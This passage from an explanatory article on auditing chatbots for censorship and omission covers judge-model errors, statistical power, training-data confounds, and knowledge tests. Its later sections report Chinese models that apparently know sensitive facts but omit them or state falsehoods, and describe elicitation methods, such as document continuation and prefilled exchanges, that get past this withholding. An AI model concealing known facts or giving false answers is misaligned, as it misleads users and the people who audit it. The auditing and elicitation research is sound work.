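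Noels and colleagues warn that, because their panel is mostly Western, the consensus rule may exaggerate omissions by other models. The rule can also hide omissions. If three of the 14 models leave out a fact, only 79 percent mention it, and it no longer counts as expected. The results would therefore miss any fact that all three Chinese models suppressed.

### How the scorer can create a gap

Many audits now use a judge, a language model that reads each answer and labels it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort a measured rate. Applied to evasions, their formula is:

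measured rate = true rate × share of evasions caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly flagged

Suppose the chatbot evades 20 percent of questions about both Arden and Corran. The judge catches 90 percent of the evasions for each company. But it wrongly flags 5 percent of the good answers about Arden and 20 percent of those about Corran, perhaps because it counts answers about Corran as evasive if they don't dwell on the tribunal. The measured rates are 22 percent for Arden (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) and 34 percent for Corran (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), a 12-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

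The auditor can correct this by having people label a sample of answers, estimating the judge's error rates from the sample, and solving the formula for the true rate. For Corran, this gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20, which is the true rate. But the sample must include answers about both companies. Applying Arden's error rates to Corran gives (0.34 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.34 and widens the false gap to 14 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case from a comparison of two models' accuracy on biology questions, where correcting both with the same error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

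If the judge has the same error rates on both topics, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one. For example, a judge that catches 90 percent of evasions and wrongly flags 10 percent of good answers would turn true evasion rates of 30 and 15 percent into measured rates of 34 and 22 percent, reducing the gap from 15 points to 12.

Judges can also have political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer, which received average scores of 50, −62 and 15.5. The balanced answer should have scored near zero. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) compared how models' answers treat different nationalities. One judge flagged answers about 2.4 times as often for one group as for another, and a second judge about 5 times as often. Two more judges flagged nearly everything and so found almost no difference.

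Some judges mislabel many answers. One judge in *RefusalBench* (2026) labelled 58 percent of answers non-responsive, compared with 17 and 10.5 percent for two others, even though the affected answers contained long technical text. A judge may also refuse to give a verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another judge declined none. If a judge declines mostly when an answer criticises Corran, dropping the missing verdicts will bias the comparison.

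Reference answers cause similar trouble. An auditor who uses another provider's model to write the ideal answer will count every difference from that model as an omission, including differences in taste. A safer reference is a short list of facts taken from court records or reference works before anyone sees the answers. Pan and Xu, for example, required a correct answer about Gao Yu to state that she is a journalist who was arrested.

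Average length can mislead even when no judge is involved, because refusals lower it. Suppose full answers are 300 words long on both topics, refusals are 30, and the model refuses 30 percent of the time on one topic and 15 percent on the other. The averages are then 219 and about 260 words. Pan and Xu recalculated length without refusals and found that the Chinese models still wrote less on average. The auditor should report the average both with and without refusals, because removing them can also bias the comparison. If the model refuses the questions that need the longest answers, the remaining answers will be shorter for that reason alone.

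### Checking the scorer

*Poli-Bias* (2026) combines most of the available checks. It gave seven models legal scenarios in which one country attacks another, then swapped the countries' names. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, came from a company whose models were not in the test. A second judge from a different developer rescored everything, and both judges rescored some answers with the country names hidden. Two people also rated 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores.

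The second judge gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on a 15-point scale, but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order. Hiding the names barely changed the main judge's scores. The researchers also recalculated the results without refusals or answers that rejected the scenario's premise. One Qwen model's score for uneven treatment fell from 4.96 to 3.56 without refusals, so a good part of its unevenness came from refusing to answer for one country but not the other. For Corran, the auditor could replace both companies' names with "Company A" and shuffle the answers before giving them to raters who don't know the hypothesis.

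Raw agreement with human raters can overstate how well a judge classifies answers. The classifier in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) matched each of two annotators on about 92 percent of answers, but 86 percent of the sample were refusals, so labelling every answer a refusal would have done nearly as well. Agreement was 97 percent for refusals but only 49 percent for partial refusals. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

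Kappa tends to be high for plain refusals and lower for subtler evasions. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge's labels for whether a model complied agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.86. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.98. They could not score the softening of content consistently, so the researchers dropped that measure.

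Agreement on omissions falls in between. Two judges in *Remembered as Brief* (2026) checked whether answers included 39,195 important items, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.63. For one model's answers, the stricter judge found 62 percent of the items and the other found 82 percent. When the same judges decided whether an answer signalled that it had left something out, they agreed 81 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.25. An auditor who reports soft omissions should give the agreement figure for omissions, since high agreement on refusals is little evidence of agreement on omissions.

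### Why more topics help and more repeats barely do

Suppose the scoring is sound, and the auditor has tested 20 suspected topics and 20 control topics with 10 repeats each. The model refuses 30 percent of the 200 answers on suspected topics and 15 percent of the 200 on control topics. The standard error measures how much the 15-point gap would typically vary if the auditor repeated the audit with new topics and answers. Treating all 400 answers as independent gives:

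√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.041

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of about 3.65. Values above 1.96 pass the usual 5 percent test, so this looks like strong evidence.

But the answers are not independent. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so ten answers on one topic contain much less information than one answer on each of ten topics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason. Related questions cause the same problem. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

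Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, so each group's 200 answers are worth about 24 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √8.2 to 0.118, and z falls to about 1.3. The 95 percent interval for the gap now runs from −8 to 38 points, so the audit can't rule out a gap of zero.

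The next table keeps the same refusal rates and correlation but changes the numbers of topics and repeats.

| Topics in each group | Repeats | Total answers | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 0.130 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 10 | 400 | 0.118 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.116 | 1.29 |
| 80 | 1 | 160 | 0.065 | 2.31 |
| 80 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.059 | 2.55 |

Asking about 80 topics once each gives stronger evidence than asking about 20 topics 100 times each, and it takes only 4 percent as many answers. A few repeats per topic are still useful because they show how strongly answers about the same topic are correlated. If this correlation, ρ, were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the original audit would have a z of about 2.2.

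The auditor can also match each suspected topic with its own control and analyse the difference within each pair, which removes variation that the two topics share. If the refusal rates of paired topics have a correlation of 0.5, z in the original example rises to about 1.8 without any more requests.

Shared templates create another kind of dependence, because one alarming phrase in a template can raise refusals across every topic. *Poli-Bias* estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole templates at random, then checked the result by drawing whole country pairs. The Oversight Board's statistical model addresses the same problem. Such corrections can still understate uncertainty when there are few groups. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups and notes that with 11 to 20, a test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the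 time gives them 8 to 12 percent of the time.

### Testing many topics and finding no gap

An auditor may also want to know which of the 20 suspected topics the model restricts. Running 20 tests is likely to produce at least one false alarm, so the results need a correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report.

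Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, flagging topics until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the topics it flags. It finds the largest rank k at which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/20, then flags that topic and every topic with a smaller p-value. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05, Holm's method flags one topic and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four. Holm's method suits a public accusation about a particular topic, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening that the auditor will follow up with new requests. Scoring five outcomes for each topic would raise the number of tests from 20 to 100, and the correction should cover all of them.

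Failing to find a gap with these tests doesn't show that the model treats the topics equally. With 20 topics per group, 10 repeats and a correlation of 0.8, an audit would detect a real gap of 15 points only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take nearly 100 topics in each group. If the 20-topic audit had instead found refusal rates of 18 and 15 percent, the 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about −18 to 24 points, so a large restriction would still be possible. To claim that there is no meaningful gap, the auditor should decide in advance how small a gap would be unimportant, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between −5 and 5.

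## Testing whether training data explains the difference

Suppose the Corran gap survives careful scoring and enough topics. The chatbot may still only be reflecting the text it learned from.

If the training data didn't cover the tribunal ruling, the model's answer will be vague, contain an invented result or, if post-training encouraged such replies, state that it has no information. If the coverage was mostly Corran's own publicity, the answer will tend to match Corran's description of the ruling. The balance of sources can also differ by language. If Corran's parent company owned most of the newspapers in Portugal, a question in Portuguese might get an answer more favorable to Corran than the same question in English, even though nobody had restricted the model.

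Slanted training data mainly changes a model's tone and choice of facts. It doesn't easily explain a flat refusal, because web pages about a supermarket, for example, rarely say that they can't discuss it. Ruling out training data therefore matters more for an auditor who measures tone than for one who counts refusals.

### State media in the training text

China provides a real example of a single institution dominating the text in one language. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for passages that overlapped with these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use to train models.

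About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

Companies rarely publish their training text, so the researchers looked for traces of it in commercial models. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. Each model completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that these phrases were in its training data.

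To test whether such text changes answers, they continued pretraining Llama 2, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, or random Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model replied that China is a democratic country.

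This is good evidence of cause because the researchers controlled the training text. But Llama 2 is small and old, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The researchers therefore asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine human assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for other questions. When a model judged the answers, the figure for questions about China was 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

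The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues tested models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to portray the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

American companies make the commercial models in these tests, so compliance with Chinese rules probably does not explain their answers. Training text alone can probably make a model's answers more favourable to a government in one language than in another. However, the researchers measured how favourable the answers were, while most accusations of censorship concern refusals to answer.

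### A comparison based on refusals

Pan and Xu did count refusals. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, nearly all beginning "Please tell me about", and put them to four Chinese and five American models. The subjects came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually. Seven of the models date from 2023, and the researchers added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025, so the results describe models now several generations old.

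In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.2 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36.5 percent, Ernie Bot 32.0 percent and ChatGLM 9.9 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

The researchers counted short answers containing certain phrases as refusals, and Pan and Xu's notes show that the phrases included "I do not know" and "I do not have". An honest admission of ignorance would therefore count as a refusal, so missing training text could raise these refusal rates. Each model also went through 100 conversations (fewer for Ernie Bot), and each conversation contained all 145 questions in a new random order. An early refusal could have made later ones more likely, including refusals of harmless questions.

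A gap of 30 points or more is still far too large to be due to chance. Pan and Xu used three controls to test whether something other than government restrictions could explain it.

### English against Chinese

Pan and Xu found that switching prompts from English to Chinese raised refusals far less than switching from American to Chinese models. They concluded that training text can't explain the whole gap between the two groups of models.

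That conclusion depends on how much knowledge a model transfers between languages. If it transfers none, the English answers show how the model behaves without its Chinese training text, and the test is fair. If it transfers everything, the model can use a fact learned in either language to answer in both, and lacks only the facts absent from all its training text. The language of the question would then make no difference, even if missing text caused every refusal.

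Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. In the Llama 2 experiment, extra training on Chinese articles changed answers most in Chinese, less in languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and somewhat in English. Training text may therefore affect answers more than a small difference between languages would suggest.

The test can also mislead in the other direction, because post-training may work differently in each language. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* (2025) describes a developer's test of 50 requests critical of the Chinese government. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied with most of the requests in English but only about half in Chinese. R1 1776, a version of a DeepSeek model that the American company Perplexity released as "uncensored", still refused many requests in Chinese. Perplexity's changes may have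 worked better in English. If so, a language gap in refusals can come from post-training rather than from the text a model was first trained on.

Pan and Xu's supplement lists the Chinese and English versions of every question, and some differ in more than language. One asks in Chinese about "the June Fourth incident" and in English about "the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". Another asks in Chinese about online commentators and in English about "the 50 Cent Party", a derisive name for people paid to post in support of the government. Blunter English wording could raise refusals in English and hide part of the language effect. In at least one question, the Chinese wording is more sensitive because it uses "the Republic of China" where the English uses "Taiwan".

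### Thirty less-sensitive questions

Thirty of the 145 questions concern subjects that people in China can discuss more openly, such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the national Charity Law. Chinese models refused these much less often than the full set, and the gap between them and the American models was much smaller. This makes weak ability an unlikely explanation, because a model that handled Chinese politics badly should have done badly on these questions too. The result does not rule out general caution, since a cautious model might describe the Charity Law but decline to discuss a dissident.

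The published figure plots refusals on the 30 questions against refusals on all 145, which include those 30. This overlap makes the contrast look smaller than it is. If DeepSeek refused none of the 30, its overall refusal rate of 36.5 percent would mean a rate of 46 percent on the other 115 (36.5 × 145 / 115).

The way Pan and Xu chose the 30 less-sensitive questions is a bigger problem for testing the effect of training data. They used their own judgment, then searched for each topic on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to confirm that information was available. So Chinese text on these topics is easy to find, while many of the other 115 questions are about topics that are obscure as well as sensitive, such as a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. The models would therefore refuse the sensitive questions more often even if missing training text caused all the refusals.

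The obscurity of the topics can't fully explain BaiChuan's refusals. It refused most often on democratic movements, a group that includes the Tiananmen protests, which have been written about extensively outside China. The American models answered nearly all of the same questions, so their developers had collected enough text for the models to produce an answer. But BaiChuan's developers may not have collected that text, and only a knowledge test could show what their model had learned.

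### Working out a difference-in-differences

Researchers often make comparisons like this with a difference-in-differences calculation. They measure how much each group changes between two conditions, then subtract one group's change from the other's. Here, the first subtraction removes the effect of anything that makes a model wordy or terse on every topic. The second removes the effect of anything that makes sensitive topics harder for all models.

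Pan and Xu did not tabulate refusal rates for the 30 questions, but their supplement gives average answer lengths. The table shows these lengths, counted in Chinese characters and excluding refusals, at the highest temperature tested for each model.

| Model | 30 less-sensitive questions | All 145 questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 422 | 337 | −20% |
| ChatGLM | 457 | 447 | −2% |
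| Ernie Bot | 325 | 251 | −23% |
| DeepSeek | 579 | 386 | −33% |
| Llama 2 | 322 | 318 | −1% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | 331 | 328 | −1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 541 | 518 | −4% |
| GPT-4 | 416 | 390 | −6% |
| GPT-4o | 1,125 | 998 | −11% |

DeepSeek's average is 33 percent lower on the full set, and GPT-4o's is 11 percent lower. The difference-in-differences is 22 percentage points, so DeepSeek wrote less on sensitive topics than its general style and the topics' difficulty would predict.

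The choice of scale matters because GPT-4o writes long answers. DeepSeek's average answer length falls by 193 characters, still more than GPT-4o's drop of 127. But BaiChuan's falls by 85 characters, less than GPT-4o's, even though its percentage drop is larger. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

The calculation also assumes that, without a restriction, both models' answers would have shrunk by the same proportion. If DeepSeek's developers had less text about dissidents, this assumption fails, and the missing text would produce the same 22 points as a hidden constraint. A difference-in-differences can remove only causes that affect both models or both sets of topics equally.

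### The date of the Chinese rules

ChatGLM's answers barely shrink in the table, as with the American models, and it had by far the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models. The version that Pan and Xu tested derives from one released before 15 August 2023, when China's interim rules on generative AI took effect. The rules ban content such as incitement to subvert the socialist system and require many providers to pass a security assessment before release. The other three Chinese models came later and refused much more, while the American models barely changed over the same period.

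This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but the evidence comes from only one earlier model. Even if the date had no influence, the earliest of four models would have the lowest refusal rate one time in four. Pan and Xu add that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower rate. That rate was still several times that of any American model, so Chinese and American models already differed somewhat before the rules took effect.

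The rules also make it harder to treat regulation and training data as competing explanations, because regulation can cause gaps in the training text as well as refusals. The rules require lawful training data, and in 2025 China's internet regulator reported that BaiChuan had "stopped using questionable data sources".

Pan and Xu acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their study as observational and accept that training data and engineering choices may each explain part of the gap. They tested one wording per question and note that calling Ai Weiwei an artist rather than a pro-democracy activist might change the result. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, whereas in consumer apps they saw whole conversations disappear. Yet they write that their main conjecture "remains valid": Chinese companies intentionally restrict answers to comply with the government. Nothing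 in the study contradicts this, but none of the three controls distinguishes intentional restriction from missing training text.

### Why stance and refusal behave differently

Two other studies from 2026 found that the language of the prompt matters more than the choice of model, which seems to contradict Pan and Xu. Both mainly measured stance, meaning how favourably a text treats its subject.

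In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) drew 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and asked two American and two Chinese models to write about them in both languages. A typical task was a letter to the user's boss about Xi Jinping's approach to governance. A judge model labelled each text on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical, with a separate label for refusals. They then measured how much the mix of labels changed with the language or the models' country of origin, using a score that is zero when two mixes are identical. The score was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for origin. Language mattered most on Chinese issues, while origin often mattered more on American ones.

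Their results for Chinese issues show stance and refusal side by side:

| Model | Wholly favourable, English | Wholly favourable, Chinese | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

All four models became much more favourable in Chinese. Favourability rose by an average of 12.9 points in the American models and 21.3 in the Chinese ones, so the American models' rise was more than half as large as the Chinese models'. Refusal rates rose by an average of 3.4 points in the Chinese models but fell slightly in the American ones. Some of that rise is not specific to China, because Qwen-3's refusal rate also rose by 2.3 points on American issues. Refusal rates were low throughout, probably because a letter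 about a current issue is a milder request than a question about an imprisoned dissident.

The other study, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), covered more languages, testing 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and renewable energy. For every combination, the model wrote passages in favour of a position, passages against it and neutral ones. A simple classifier learned to distinguish that model's favourable passages from its critical ones, then scored where the neutral ones fell between the two. If a model's neutral passages sit closer to the favourable end in Thai than in English, the language has changed what the model presents as neutral.

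Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in that position, topic for 26 percent and the choice of model for 12 percent. But only 12 percent of all the variation was systematic, so language explained about 7 percent of the total. Most of the nonsystematic variation came from differences in prompt wording within the same combination of language, topic and model. A single pair of answers in two languages would therefore reveal very little.

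The models also varied in similar ways across languages and topics. When Amayuelas and colleagues left one model out, the average of the other ten predicted its pattern with a correlation of 0.61. One would expect this if the developers trained their models on overlapping web text. But every model also received the same translated phrases, and the researchers can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of those phrases.

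Refusals, by contrast, varied widely across models. The researchers confirmed 790 refusals among nearly 74,000 passages, and three models produced 84 percent of them. GPT-5.4-mini refused 366 times, while Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large never refused. Language remained the largest systematic influence on stance after the researchers removed the combinations affected by refusals.

Prompt language can matter most for stance while the choice of model matters most for refusals, probably because developers train on much of the same text but decide separately what their models should decline. A question in Chinese draws every model towards views common in Chinese text, but a refusal depends more on each company's post-training and filters. Pan and Xu also chose many of their subjects because Chinese censors had suppressed them, whereas the 14 topics in *Clash of Languages* are ordinary subjects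 of debate in many countries.

Stance still doesn't reflect training text alone, because a developer can teach a model to praise officials as well as to refuse. Refusals can also distort a measurement of stance. Waight and colleagues reran their language comparison on newer models, and *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the prompts in one or both languages and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent. A judge comparing a refusal with a real answer usually picks the real answer as more favourable, so a model that refuses in English but answers in Chinese would appear to favour the government in Chinese. For the rerun, the researchers dropped any prompt that a model had refused in either language.

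### Stronger controls

One improvement is to compare two forms of the same language. People in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where mainland censorship has influenced text less. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found evidence of censorship bias in every model it covered. According to a summary by Lantern, answers to prompts in Simplified characters were more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text than answers to the same prompts in Traditional characters. Grammar or general cultural style is less likely to explain this gap than a gap between Chinese and English answers. But the comparison probably understates the effect of training text, because when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on Simplified text, its answers in Traditional Chinese also changed.

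The most direct way to find out whether a fact was missing from the training text is to search it, but this works fully only for models whose developers have published all of it. An auditor could count the documents that mention the tribunal ruling against Corran and those that mention a similar ruling against Arden. If 4,000 documents mention Corran's ruling and 3,500 mention Arden's, but the model brings up only Arden's, scarcity is a poor explanation. The auditor should also check where the documents come from, because 4,000 copies of one press release would teach the model Corran's version of events. For other models, a public collection such as CulturaX gives only a rough idea of what they were trained on, since each company selects and filters its own text.

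An auditor with an open-weight model can also change the training data, as Waight and colleagues did. If the model mentions the ruling after further training on news reports about it, missing data may have caused the omission. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because further training can also make a model less likely to refuse.

**Before and after post-training.** Some developers release the base model along with the finished assistant. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so a gap that appears only in the assistant must have come from something introduced after pretraining. Because a base model only continues documents, the auditor gives both versions the opening lines of a newspaper article about each company's labour disputes to continue.

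Suppose the two versions mention the tribunal rulings at these rates:

| Version | Corran's ruling | Arden's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 60% |
| After post-training | 5% | 58% |

Mentions of Corran's ruling fall by 50 percentage points and mentions of Arden's by 2, a difference-in-differences of 48 points. Missing pretraining text can't explain this, because the base model mentions Corran's ruling almost as often as Arden's. If the base model had mentioned Corran's ruling only 5 percent of the time, missing pretraining text would be the more likely cause.

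The same comparison is less informative when the base model already has a slant. Post-training may leave the slant in place, as it did in the Llama 2 experiment, where the researchers gave every version standard English post-training before testing it. Even a clear change after post-training doesn't prove there is a rule about Corran, because general caution could also cause that change.

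## Testing whether the model knows what it leaves out

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant is possible only when the developer has released both. Otherwise, the auditor has to test the finished assistant's knowledge, for example with a neutral quiz about tribunal rulings. If the assistant identifies the ruling in the quiz but leaves it out of every answer about Corran, ignorance doesn't explain the omission.

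### Designing a knowledge test

A good question doesn't contain its own answer. "Which supermarket chain lost a tribunal case over unpaid breaks?" is better than "Did Corran lose a tribunal case over unpaid breaks?", because a model that tends to agree with the user would say yes to the second without knowing about the case. If the question offers four chains, a guess will be right a quarter of the time, so the auditor should ask about many different rulings. A model that guesses on 20 such questions will get 5 right on average, and 10 or more only about 1.4 percent of the time. Asking one question 20 times is no substitute, because the model may make the same guess every time. The auditor can also include a few rulings that never happened. If the model confidently names a chain for those, its correct answers are weaker evidence that it knows about the real rulings.

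The auditor then checks which of the known facts appear in the model's ordinary answers. In this invented example, the model never mentions a fact that it fails in the quiz:

| | Corran | Arden |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the quiz | 40 | 40 |
| Facts the model knows | 16 | 32 |
| Known facts that appear in ordinary answers | 8 | 24 |
| Omissions as a share of all facts | 80% | 40% |
| Omissions as a share of known facts | 50% | 25% |

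The gap shrinks from 40 points to 25 when the auditor counts only facts that the model knows. Missing knowledge therefore explains part of the gap, but the model still omits known facts about Corran twice as often.

A failed quiz is harder to interpret, because a restriction on Corran's name could also block the quiz answers. Asking in another language sometimes helps. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 of his English questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when he asked in Chinese. The English answers show that the model had learned the facts, even if it can't recall all of them in Chinese.

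### Correct answers that appear only sometimes

To measure how much Qwen3's occasional correct answers reveal, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects that are sensitive in China, including Falun Gong, the Dalai Lama and the Great Leap Forward. They kept 90 that Qwen3-32B had answered inaccurately, and used GPT-4.1-mini to produce more than 1,500 reference facts for judging the answers.

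A single answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45 percent of the reference facts on average. Taking ten answers to each question together, the researchers counted 69 percent of the facts as mentioned, 22 percent as contradicted and 9 percent as never mentioned. For a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share of facts mentioned rose from 14 to 27 percent.

A model is unlikely to guess an unusual name or an exact date correctly, so even one correct answer can be good evidence that it knows the fact. Getting that answer may take many tries. If the correct answer appears 5 percent of the time, it has a 40 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten tries and a 95 percent chance in 60.

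But correct answers can also be rare on subjects that nobody had reason to restrict. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which record label a musician belonged to, and collected 1,000 answers to each. For 9 percent of the questions, a measurement of the model's internal activity ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the model fails to give facts it knows about Arden before treating a rare answer about Corran as suspicious.

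Casademunt and colleagues picked the 90 worst-answered questions from 960, which would produce a poor score on almost any subject, so their percentages overstate how often Qwen3 is wrong about Chinese politics in general. The reference facts are also only as reliable as GPT-4.1-mini, and any mistakes it made would count against a model that answered correctly.

### Making the missing facts easier to obtain

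Elicitation means changing the circumstances so that a model reveals something it usually leaves out. Casademunt and colleagues tried putting general questions and answers into the conversation before the sensitive question, having the model continue a document instead of replying as an assistant, training it further on general examples of honesty, and altering its internal activity. They then took the most promising methods that don't require access to a model's weights and tested them on larger models.

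The table compares ordinary questions with the method that produced the highest honesty score for each model. The score runs from 0 to 100.

| Model and method | Honesty score | Facts mentioned | Answers with falsehoods | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, earlier questions and answers | 66.1 | 72.3% | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, ordinary | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
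| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, honesty training | 40.2 | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, ordinary | 15.3 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, document | 82.6 | 61.8% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, ordinary | 27.1 | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, document | 75.6 | 52.6% | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini serves as an uncensored comparison, but its score is partly a comparison with itself because it also supplied the reference facts.

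The improvements are strong evidence that the Chinese models had learned many of the missing facts. None of the added material concerned the sensitive subjects, so it couldn't have taught the models the answers. Guessing more often wouldn't explain the improvements either, because it should produce more contradictions as well as more correct facts. Across ten answers from DeepSeek-R1, the document method raised the share of facts mentioned from 26 to 87 percent and lowered the share contradicted from 25 to 2 percent.

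It is less clear why the methods worked. Earlier exchanges helped even when they were random chat unrelated to truthfulness, and further training on ordinary chat data sometimes helped too. The researchers suggest that some methods weaken the model's ability to hide information rather than make it more honest.

Reducing refusals is not enough to recover facts. One method nearly eliminated refusals in the smaller Qwen3 model, but the share of answers containing falsehoods rose from 45 to 58 percent.

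Elicitation also needs a control topic, because a better prompt can improve answers about anything. If a method raises the share of facts mentioned from 15 to 75 percent for Corran but only from 70 to 78 percent for Arden, the 52-point difference in gains is some evidence that something specific was holding back the Corran answers. If both shares rise by similar amounts, the method may just bring out more detail on any subject.

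### Facts in the reasoning but not in the answer

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the chatbot's reasoning mentions the tribunal ruling and its answer doesn't, the auditor has evidence from a single try that the chatbot knew about the ruling and left it out.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each as a "social issue in China". The service returned an error for four topics and an empty response for eight. For another 72, the reasoning contained at least one of the prompt's keywords but the answer contained none. The researchers classed these answers as censored.

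Each answer's score was the number of topic words in the answer divided by the number in the reasoning. The topic words came from the user's prompt, so a model can repeat "Pantu protest" in its reasoning without knowing anything about Pantu, and the score doesn't test knowledge. An answer can also discuss the protest as "the incident" and score zero, or repeat the keyword and leave out every important fact.

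None of the 20 topics unrelated to China lost all its keywords, but this control group was small. Even if the true rate were 11 percent, roughly the rate for the sensitive topics, a sample of 20 would contain no such cases about one time in ten. The control prompts also differed in wording as well as topic, because they asked about a "social issue" without naming a country. The differences among the Chinese topics are more persuasive. Keywords disappeared most often for legal institutions, politics and history, and never for technology or the environment, although those last two groups contained only 37 topics combined.

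Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have written. R1's real answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "government" and "policy". They also lacked "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which V3 would naturally use if it were reviewing the reasoning instead of answering the original question. The comparison therefore can't show whether R1 removed those ideas or V3 added them.

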